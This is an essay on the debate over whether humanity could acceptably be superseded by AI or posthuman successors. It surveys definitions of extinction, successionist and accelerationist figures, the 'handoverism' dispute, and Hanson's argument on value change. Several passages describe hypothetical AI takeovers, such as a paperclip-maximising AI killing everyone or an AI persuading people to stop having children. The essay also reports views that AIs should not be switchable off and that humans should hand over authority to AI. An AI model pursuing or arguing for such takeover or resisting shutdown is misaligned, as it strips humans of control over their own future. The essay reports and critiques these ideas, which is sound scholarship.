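# Fear of a future shaped by beings unlike us, and the case for and against accepting human extinction

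## What does it mean to accept that humanity may be superseded?

Most people who write about human extinction treat it as about the worst thing that could happen. A minority argue that it could be acceptable, or even good, if other intelligent beings carry on in our place. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made this view more relevant in practice, because machines now look like the most likely successors. The debate draws on moral philosophy and forecasting, and also on psychology, because people disagree about whether fear of such a future is sound judgement or only a reaction to the unfamiliar. People can also argue without actually disagreeing, because they use "extinction" for several different futures and "accepting" for several different attitudes.

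Suppose that three hundred years from now the world is rich and peaceful, disease is rare, the cities are beautiful, and observatories find something new every week, but humans no longer exist. Would that be a disaster?

It is hard to judge a future of peaceful, handsome cities without humans unless we know what happened to the humans, whether they had any say in it, and who lives in the cities now. If somebody killed the humans, that was the largest crime in history. If they dwindled because fewer and fewer of them wanted children, there may have been no crime at all. The cities' inhabitants might be our own descendants, so altered that a biologist would classify them as another species. They might also be machines that enjoy their lives, or machines that feel nothing. If they feel nothing, the cities, like an automated warehouse, contain no moral patients, the philosophers' term for beings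 whose interests count morally for their own sake (a dog is one on most views, a thermostat is not). Some readers will feel that no answer could make this future acceptable, because a world without humans is a disaster whatever else it contains, but that position needs an argument as much as the others do.

### Three ways to end up with no humans

The bleakest version is extinction without successors, in which humanity disappears and no other intelligent beings carry on in its place. In replacement, other intelligent beings, usually AIs, take humanity's place. In gradual change, humans turn into something else over generations, each raising the next, until nobody is left whom we would recognise as one of us.

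In the polemical essay *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Torres (2023) gives an example of each kind of succession. In the case of change, people edit their children's genes, connect their brains to computers and stop ageing. A new species appears within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* eventually die out. In the case of replacement, computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines, and human numbers then fall to zero. Neither case requires violence. The difference is that only the altered humans are descended from earlier humans. Replacement need not involve extinction, since humans could survive without control over anything, and Torres imagines successors who keep us in pens like sheep or at home like dogs.

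The essay calls extinction "terminal" when our species is gone for good, "final" when it is gone and has left no successor, and "normative" when successors exist but lack something they ought to have, usually consciousness. These terms help classify the stock example of an AI that lacks alignment, meaning that its goals and conduct don't match what the people concerned want. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it takes everyone apart for raw material. Torres observes that the AI is still there afterwards. Humanity therefore has a very capable successor, so the outcome is replacement rather than final extinction, and it must be bad because of how the successor took over and what it is like.

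These distinctions are not firm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a technical report on how AI research might avoid causing human extinction, illustrates the difficulty with uploaded minds. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how people might replace their brains with digital emulations of their minds. The economist Robin Hanson later imagined an economy in which such emulations do most of the work, after their owners have modified them and selected the most productive. It is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if the emulations kept running but no biological humans remained.

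That world could fit any of the three outcomes. If an emulation of you is still you, nobody has died and humanity is simply made of a different material. If it is a new being with your memories, a population of machines has replaced the people it copied. If the emulations have no experiences, humanity has gone extinct without successors in the sense most people would care about, even if the emulations keep working. Hanson's version is harder still to classify, because even someone who counts the first upload as human may not say the same of its ten-thousandth copy, which competition has reduced to its marketable traits. Critch and Krueger decline to settle the question because they think the answer makes little difference to the safety work they recommend. That may be right for engineers, but it does not help anyone trying to decide whether to mind such a future. A philosophical paper titled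 *‘Humanity’* argues that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which in turn depends on what we value about humans.

### A definition that leaves humans out

The field's most influential definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Many readers will not expect the definition to cover all Earth-originating intelligent life rather than only humans.

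The definition of existential catastrophe does not include the word "human". If the inhabitants of a rich and peaceful world are intelligent, trace their origin to Earth, and have good lives with a good future ahead of them, their world is not a catastrophe under this definition, whether they are our descendants or our machines. The definition can even count against a future that stays human. Torres quotes Bostrom as holding that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

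Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, argues that if "humanity" just means intelligent life that began on Earth, then an AI that killed every person alive would itself count as humanity, and human extinction would not have occurred. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" somewhat more narrowly, to include any descendants of ours, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. So a person who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and a person who hopes to see it superseded can both sincerely say they oppose human extinction.

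In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres argues that some notable signatories meant extinction in the broad sense and would not much mind losing the species itself. The term is ambiguous, but the evidence for the accusation is thin. It consists of quotations from a handful of writers, with no count of what the signatories think. Nor does Bostrom's definition imply indifference to losing the species. Its clause about desirable development rules out the paperclip world, and leaving an event off the list of existential catastrophes does not make it permissible. Building something splendid afterwards would not undo an AI's killing of eight billion people. Torres grants this, and says that on the broad definitions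 such an event would be closer to genocide than to the murder of everyone.

By Critch and Krueger's definition, a sufficiently powerful AI is misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. An AI that fills the galaxy with happy successors and leaves no breathable air might pass Bostrom's test, but it would fail theirs. They chose human survival as the threshold largely because it is concrete and because most people can agree that it matters without first agreeing on what a good future is.

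### Going extinct and being extinct

People can condemn even the simplest outcome, extinction without successors, for different reasons. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, just as dying differs from being dead. Someone may dread a painful death and feel nothing about the time after it, or may dread both.

Three cases in the paper illustrate the distinction. In one, a superintelligent AI persuades everybody, by good arguments and without coercion, that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. In another, the AI attacks with drones and engineered pathogens. In the last, it kills everyone instantly, without warning or pain. The end state is the same in all three, and only the process differs. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the process (an "equivalence" view, in Torres's terms) will find the attack horrifying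 but have no objection to the gradual extinction. Their view of the instant, painless killing will depend on whether they think death harms a person who never notices it, which Epicurus denied.

"Further-loss" views count the state of being extinct as a loss in addition to any harm done in the process of going extinct. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy, but he held that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Derek Parfit's well-known comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone relies on the same difference between partial and total loss. "Pro-extinctionist" views hold that being extinct would be better than our continued existence, though most people who hold them still condemn any violent route to it.

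Torres leans towards the equivalence view but stresses that this is no reason for calm. Going extinct might hurt in ways that no other catastrophe does. People in trouble console each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but the last generation would know that it was. So someone can hold that being extinct is no loss and still think that almost every realistic way of going extinct would be an atrocity.

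The disagreement over the state of extinction reflects two families of views about whose well-being counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. An empty world therefore counts as the loss of every good life that could have been lived in it.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The generations that extinction would prevent never exist, so their absence is not part of what makes extinction bad.

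The rich and peaceful world can be acceptable on both the total view and a person-affecting view. On the total view, it is acceptable if its inhabitants are numerous and happy enough, because a machine's well-being, if it has any, counts as much as anyone else's. On a person-affecting view, it is acceptable if the last humans died out willingly and without suffering. Whether the inhabitants are human doesn't matter on either view. A reader who still feels that something has gone badly wrong needs a further premise about humans in particular.

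### Three things "accepting extinction" can mean

Someone who says they accept the end of humanity may think it would not be bad. According to Torres, for example, the philosopher Jan Narveson holds that there would be nothing bad about people freely deciding to have no children, even if the species ended as a result, and so we have no duty to keep it going.

They may instead be accepting some risk of extinction for the sake of a benefit. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He now runs OpenAI, which is trying to build it, and he has spoken of fusion power and cures for all human diseases as possible benefits. Torres also quotes a 2015 interview in which Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime. That sounds like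 a joke, so his conduct is better evidence of his views. He signed the 2023 statement, and nothing he has done suggests that he thinks extinction would be fine.

Accepting that humanity may be superseded can also mean resigning oneself to a forecast. In a 1951 lecture that Critch and Krueger quote, Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip us, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In that passage he neither welcomes the prospect nor proposes to stop it.

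Arguments for one of these attitudes do very little to support the others. Narveson's argument depends on nobody being harmed, so it can't justify a gamble in which losing means everyone alive dies. The case for taking such a gamble assumes that losing would be terrible. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one in a hundred chance of killing her can still think her death would be a loss; she has weighed the risk against the benefit. How much risk of extinction it could be rational to run depends on the odds and the stakes, which Narveson's argument doesn't address.

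Michael Da Silva, an ethicist at the University of Toronto, comes closest to joining the two. He argues that on most plausible consequentialist theories (those that judge acts by their results), extinction is not necessarily bad, because sufficiently large gains to the present generation could offset the loss of future well-being. Narveson reaches a similar conclusion, but he finds no loss in a freely chosen end, whereas Da Silva accepts that there is a loss and argues that it could be outweighed. Someone who doubts that any benefit to people now alive could be that large can therefore accept Da Silva's whole framework and still think extinction would be bad.

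Predicting that humanity will be superseded is different from accepting it. The fact that something will happen does not make it good, and people can expect to die without thinking death is good. If machines will take over whatever anybody does, there is also no gamble to accept or refuse. Some people still combine prediction with acceptance. Moravec, whom Torres quotes, was cheerful about his own forecast that humanity would not outlast the century, and he suggested ways to help its replacement along. But if our help makes a difference, our opposition might too, so the forecast depends on what people do. Resignation could then lead people to allow an extinction they could have prevented. Critch and Krueger have a category for AI systems that would lead humanity to extinction along a path where people could have prevented it at every point but never did.

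## Who has said that machines will or should inherit the world?

Turing knew his forecast was not new. His 1951 lecture refers to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist, who had written in the 1860s about machines taking control. People have repeated the prediction ever since, for different reasons and with very different feelings about it. Butler said he wanted the machines destroyed, Turing was uneasy, and Moravec was delighted, so it matters what each writer expected, why, and whether he liked it.

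### From Butler to de Garis

Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", in which he argued that humans were building the creature that would replace them as the dominant one on Earth. Machines had gone from the lever to the steamship far faster than any animal had evolved, he wrote, their makers kept improving them, and more and more people spent their working lives tending them. He expected that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and thought we would probably be better off that way than in our present wild state.

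After describing this fairly comfortable future, Butler called for war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because he was a satirist and reused the material in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. If the letter is taken at face value, he predicted that machines would replace humans and opposed it, but he did not predict extinction, because the humans live on as livestock.

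In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal supposed that people with worn-out bodies would move their brains into machinery, which would keep them alive and give them new senses and limbs. Later they would link their brains and think together. He saw no obvious place to stop once doctors could replace organs, and he thought the unaltered human was an evolutionary dead end. The change would be gradual, since the mechanical people would begin as ordinary ones. Bernal mostly approved, though he expected others to find the new people monstrous. He also imagined the species splitting in two, with the unaltered humans living on Earth in something like a zoo, run so well that they would not know they were in one.

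Turing gave two talks on the subject in 1951. In a lecture, he based his forecast on two advantages machines would have, which were that they would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. On BBC radio, he said that even if we could control the machines by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and that it was a fair reason for anxiety.

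Moravec was far more cheerful. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second and that a supercomputer would match it by 2010. He also argued that human knowledge no longer depends on our genes, because we pass it on through culture, and that machines could soon carry that culture forward without us. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his conclusion that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". He welcomed this because the machines would be "the children of our minds", and parents do not usually resent their children for outliving them. His approval depends on this comparison, which later writers have kept using, since the hardware estimate and the point about culture support only his prediction.

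Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, also approved, but much less comfortably. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he argued from physics that a computer able to store a bit of information on a single atom could be trillions of times more capable than a brain. He called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected humanity to split between "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who oppose building them. He thought the two sides would fight a war that killed billions of people. He counted himself a Cosmist, though he admitted that artilects might exterminate us. Of these five writers, he comes closest to accepting extinction as a risk worth running.

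### The argument reaches the AI industry

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk argued about whether machines should inherit the world at a birthday party in 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a *Business Insider* report that Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, and that Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Their disagreement over AI apparently ended their friendship. The term, more often spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics, where it describes people who give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

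The physicist Max Tegmark gives a fuller version of Page's view in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), where Page argues that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Both accounts are secondhand, so they are better evidence of what he argued than of his exact words. But they agree that Page was recommending a future in which digital minds are free to win, not just predicting one.

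Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. In March 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Truthdig quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, even though the machines might "displace us from existence". When a reporter raised the subject for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that biological extinction was not the point, because our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

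In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David A. Price about people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", with Sutton as a leading example. In the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for misbehaving. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK "if it was really true" that we were holding the universe back, though he did not claim that we were.

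Sutton had given his reasons for expecting succession the month before, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or consensus runs the world, so nobody can call a halt. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they will not stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power. He said these steps together make succession inevitable, either to AIs or to AI-augmented humans. The argument depends mostly on the last step, which describes a tendency with plenty of exceptions, since the cleverest people do not run most countries. None of the four steps shows whether we should be pleased about succession. Sutton said we could choose to regard the machines as part of humanity and be proud of them, or to regard them as alien and be horrified. Someone who makes the first choice can deny that humanity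 has been replaced.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned the attitude into a movement. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as "Based Beff Jezos", founded it in 2022 and has called it a kind of religion based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Its supporters advocate building advanced AI as fast as possible. A website promoting the movement, which Astral Codex Ten also quotes, treats technological progress under capitalism as inevitable and professes "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Having no affinity for humans is different from wanting them gone, but it would still be unwise to put someone indifferent to humans in charge of their safety.

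The name also recalls an older and darker accelerationism. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a process that would produce an artificial superintelligence and extinguish humanity. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says that Land's ideas differ radically from today's versions. Land starts from the claim that humans are not exceptional and that none of our values will outlast us. Much of e/acc, by contrast, promises that superintelligence will solve humanity's problems, so a supporter can expect to survive and benefit from it.

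Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has done the most to organise people around the question. He argues that we should aim to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. An AI that merely defeated us would not meet his standard, and his criteria do not establish whether anyone could build one that did. He dismisses the hope of keeping humans in charge for ever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". In June 2025 he held a symposium on the worthy successor in San Francisco, though attending did not commit anyone to his conclusion. Some sympathetic readers take him to be questioning whether humans must always rule, without assuming that AIs should replace them.

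Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between Page's and Musk's. He would accept AI successors if they were conscious, lived as distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy, and he would be most willing if they did not want to replace us by force. But he doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default, and he thinks people should work to make them before ceding anything.

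### What "successionism" covers

Rudolf L, an essayist who published a series against "successionism" in 2026, credits the word to Andrew Critch, an opponent of the idea and co-author of the ARCHES report. He separates two views that the name covers. "Control successionism" holds that AIs should steer the future instead of humans. "Experiential successionism" holds that a universe with only AIs left to experience it could be as good as ours, or better. A person who wants wise machines to govern a world full of people could accept the first view and reject the second.

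Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term is too narrow because it covers only people who want separate, newly made machines to displace us. It therefore hides a second group, who want to become the successors themselves through enhancement or by uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to quarrel in public about which kind of extinction is best.

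Torres's leading example of the second group is Sam Altman. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Altman guessed that we could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) The article concludes that Altman regards human extinction as the best case. That overstates his view, because he offers merging as the alternative to fading away. His examples of merging range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and few people would consider the latter a form of extinction. He has also said that he would love to have his brain uploaded, which gives Torres's reading stronger support.

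Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people read this as a wish for machines to replace humans. One of them, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying. Such a wish would be a big change from Musk's view at the birthday party. But he doesn't say in the post whether humans come along, and one sentence is not enough to tell which side he is on.

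Torres argues that even the moderates count as extinctionists. Many of them want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and thinks it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans could use for other things. If that is right, anyone who works to create posthumans is working towards our extinction, whatever they intend. But we can't infer what people want from the consequences of their views. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has written hopefully about extending human abilities, would probably never say that our species should die out.

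In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026), an astronomer sympathetic to transhumanism, argues that transhumanists should not be grouped with people who welcome human extinction. He is reviewing two books, one of which, Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), describes both groups as looking forward to a world without us. In Kirsch's account, "Anthropocene antihumanists" would welcome our disappearance for the sake of nature, and transhumanists want to replace us with something better. Ćirković objects that extinction prevents all further choices, whereas changing ourselves leaves them open. He adds that most living transhumanists do not regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

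He blames the confusion on a mistake about evolution. Many futurists and their critics, he says, assume that new forms of life must eliminate old ones. But bacteria survived the arrival of cells with nuclei and found new places to live, and birds flourished alongside mammals. So calling AI the next step in evolution does not imply that it will exterminate us.

These examples show that coexistence is possible, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats extinction as part of what progress means. They give less reason to think it likely, because bacteria don't compete with us for most of what we want, while the other human species, which wanted much the same things as our ancestors, are all extinct. Ćirković's claim about what most transhumanists think may well be true, but he gives no count to support it.

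### The quarrel over handing over control

By late 2026 a related argument had begun inside the AI companies about whether humans should let AIs govern, an idea critics call "handoverism". Ruxandra Teslo, a biologist turned writer, helped to start the public argument after moving to San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes her conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was better than everyone dying. She found that many people there saw such an AI as one of the better outcomes.

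Two weeks later the news site Axios reported that the dispute had reached the industry's leaders. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described it as a clash over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources said that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly rejected the idea, and Altman had called for humans to keep authority over the future. Both men run competitors, so their objections may be sincere but also serve their business interests. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the account and said that the company trains its Claude system to preserve human control.

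Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and that he said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. In the same post, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always recommended it as faster and more decisive than democracy. He also distinguished governing from doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, and thought that automating more of these tasks was often, but not always, desirable.

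Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have expressed support more plainly. Williams may be right about the other leaders. But Amodei has explicitly denied it in detail, and his denial is better evidence of his stated position than an inference from his writing, though it can't show what he would do under pressure.

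Both sides also use "control" loosely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI, and they might lose it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. A handover could therefore range from delegating a ministry's paperwork to giving up any say in what happens to us. It need not involve anyone's death, so a person can support a handover without accepting human extinction, although extinction would be much harder to prevent afterwards if the AI turned out to pursue it.

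### Who is against it

The bluntest opponent is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who did foundational work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. He told *Jacobin* that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought it should be a crime. The journalist Sigal Samuel took a more philosophical approach in *Vox* on 28 May 2026. Her article, as quoted by Torres, defines successionists as people who think that AIs could become our moral superiors, so that it is wrong even to align them with human values. It bothered Samuel that classical humanism has no good answer to this. If humans matter because we are the most rational creatures, then a more rational machine ought to matter more. Samuel sketched a new humanism that might answer the successionists.

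Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, disputes the premise that the machines are rivals for our place. In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she argues that current AI systems reflect patterns in what people have already said and done, much as a mirror reflects a face without having one. She thinks the danger is that we will measure ourselves against the reflection and lose confidence in our own abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chatbots are humanity's heirs. It has less force against Sutton, who told Patel that he doesn't think language models are the way to real intelligence either.

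The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has argued against successionism on X and in her newsletter. Rudolf L's essays are among the longest attempts to refute it. He asks the reader to imagine an enthusiast who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that have more of every quality people say they like in trees. Most of us would refuse, without feeling obliged to define what makes a real forest good. He thinks successionists make the same offer about love and happiness. When they name an ultimate value such as complexity, he points out that some mathematical measures of complexity are highest for random noise. He argues that people may defend their own place in the world without first proving that they are its best possible occupants.

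Some of Rudolf L's readers were unconvinced and replied that one can imagine a better forest, with taller trees and no ticks. He grants that successionism draws on an admirable tradition of extending moral concern to people and animals whom earlier generations ignored, but he thinks successionists keep the abstraction from that tradition and forget the people. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why such a view might spread, which is a different question from whether it is true.

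### How many people hold the view

The evidence on how many people hold this view is mostly impressions. Price's essay describes it as a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that he constantly heard AI researchers say at dinners and parties that it is unjust to favour people over AI. Lanier thought that the believers were few but held positions of great influence. Rudolf L, who has every reason to emphasise the danger, thinks they are still few but gaining influence. Both men are describing the people they happen to meet, who may not act on what they say at parties.

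Williams relays an informal estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the companies. This is the only figure in circulation, and Teslo had been in the city for three weeks when she made it. Her estimate concerns who should govern, so it doesn't measure the share of researchers who would accept extinction.

Press coverage is a poor guide too. Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, presented Price's essay about a niche view to readers of the website Futurism under a much bolder headline. The hopes it describes were not secret, since the people who held them had given interviews to a national newspaper. Articles keep naming the same few people, chiefly Page and Sutton, which makes the group look larger than it is. A survey could do better if it asked AI researchers separately whether they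 expect machines to replace us, whether they would mind, and what they would do to prevent it. Turing and Moravec, for example, would have given similar answers to the first question but very different answers to the second.

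## How different from us would our descendants be even without AI?

Robin Hanson, the economist who imagined an economy of uploaded minds, argued in 2023 that our descendants would not share our values, with or without AI. ChatGPT had by then alarmed many people into calling for a pause in AI development. People debating whether machines should inherit the world usually assume that, if we kept machines out, the future would go to people much like us, and Hanson rejects that assumption.

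### Hanson's argument

Hanson says that human cultures are very plastic, so what people value depends heavily on where and when they grow up. He says cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and he expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours. If the change comes fast enough, some of us will live alongside descendants who are more powerful than we are and want different things.

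At fifty times today's rate, a decade would bring as much change as five hundred years at today's pace. Hanson also imagines a decade that brings a thousand years of change, which would take a hundredfold rise. Even the fiftyfold rate would bring far more change in a decade than there has been since Columbus, because the world changed more slowly for most of that time. World output now doubles about every fifteen years, so five hundred years at that pace would bring 33 doublings. By Hanson's count, there had been about 26 in the two million years up to 2008. If values keep pace with growth, people at the end of the fiftyfold decade would differ from us in their values more than we differ from the earliest hunter-gatherers.

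That conclusion is hard to believe, so at least one of the premises probably needs weakening. The claim about plasticity is the safest. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. But anthropologists have found that some things vary much less across cultures, such as grief for the dead and affection for children, and our shared biology presumably makes some values very hard to sustain for long.

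### Where the fiftyfold figure comes from

Hanson's expectation of much faster change goes back to his work on very long-run growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 estimates of world output, reaching back two million years, and fitted them with a few long phases of steady growth. Within each phase, output doubles at a fixed interval. Then a new way of living spreads and the interval shrinks enormously. He gave round figures for the phases in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

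| Phase | Output doubles about every | Speed-up over the phase before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 (by 2008) |

Another transition like these would make the economy grow 60 to 250 times as fast. Dividing fifteen years by those numbers gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months. In his article, Hanson gives a week to a month, which better fits his estimate of a doubling time of about six years for industry once its effects are fully felt.

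In the earlier paper he modelled the transition between phases by combining the output of the old economy, *x*, with that of the new one, *y*, as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the transition more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and at 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as much as it displaced them.

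The forecast is sensitive to the choice of model. Hanson's preferred model gave a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A cruder model that only added the phases together gave four possible doubling times. The slowest was four years, about a fourfold speed-up on today, and two of the four were speed-ups of less than fiftyfold. Hanson had reasons to distrust the cruder model, which needed an extra phase with no obvious meaning. But when he used only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century, the cruder model did better. It predicted a 35-fold increase and his preferred model a 22-fold one, while the actual increase was 37-fold.

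The larger difficulty is that there have been only two such transitions. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier phase, though brain growth is not economic growth. He had just two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC. History may not have come in phases at all. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Hanson himself thinks it would be foolish either to be confident that the pattern will continue or to ignore it.

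The model is an awkward basis for claims about a future without AI, because Hanson's leading candidate for the cause of another jump was machine intelligence. He concluded that the cause would have to relieve the economy's one permanent shortage, which is human time and attention. Coefficient Giving also finds that standard growth models tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these predictions are fragile, because growth eventually settles down if the returns to adding machines diminish even slightly.

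Hanson could reply that the machines he had in mind were copies of human brains, which would start out with human values and might fairly count as our descendants. But most people don't picture a world full of copied brains when they imagine a future without AI. Without either AI or brain copying, we have little reason to expect a fiftyfold speed-up.

The slower version of the argument doesn't require change to speed up. In *The future of values*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggests that if things go on as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors. This is much easier to accept than Hanson's version, but it means we would not come into conflict with those descendants, because we would have been dead for centuries.

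### Do values keep pace with growth?

The link between growth and values can be tested directly only over recent decades, because there are no surveys of people's values from earlier centuries. The best source is the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, sex and politics since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers to the same 40 questions from about 406,000 people in 76 countries.

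Survey results show that values can change a lot within a lifetime, and not always in the same direction. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, especially those about tolerance and personal freedom.

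Growth alone doesn't explain this. Income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020 in both Hong Kong and Canada, but their values changed in different ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always justifiable, the average view of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada. These differences don't undermine Hanson's argument, which depends on growth setting the speed of change, not its direction.

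Other results are harder for him to explain. On the seven questions where countries had moved furthest apart, the averages for Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable, although several Asian economies were growing faster than almost anywhere in the West. Geographic proximity has also become a better predictor of whether two countries share values, and similar religions matter too, even between countries of similar wealth. If growth were eroding old values, we would expect inherited differences like these to fade. But the seven questions are an unusual sample, because Jackson and Medvedev chose them for how far countries had diverged on them. A society can also change at different rates on different questions. In Hong Kong, for example, views on sex stayed fairly stable while views on how to raise children changed quickly.

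Some work on the same survey supports Hanson better. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that "emancipative" values, which put personal freedom above obedience, had risen in almost every country he studied. They rose fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, rising wealth predicted a shift towards these values, and the values also predicted rising wealth. But Welzel extrapolated backwards for countries that had not yet joined the survey in its early years, so part of that trend is an assumption.

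On balance, richer societies do seem to change their values, but there is no evidence in these data that doubling the growth rate would double the speed of the change. The link may also break at high speeds, because part of the change came from older people dying and younger people with different views replacing them. A human generation takes about 25 years however fast the economy grows, but at fifty times the pace, all the change that the survey recorded between 1981 and 2022 would have to happen in about ten months. Copied brains running on fast computers might escape this limit.

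### Values that nobody chose

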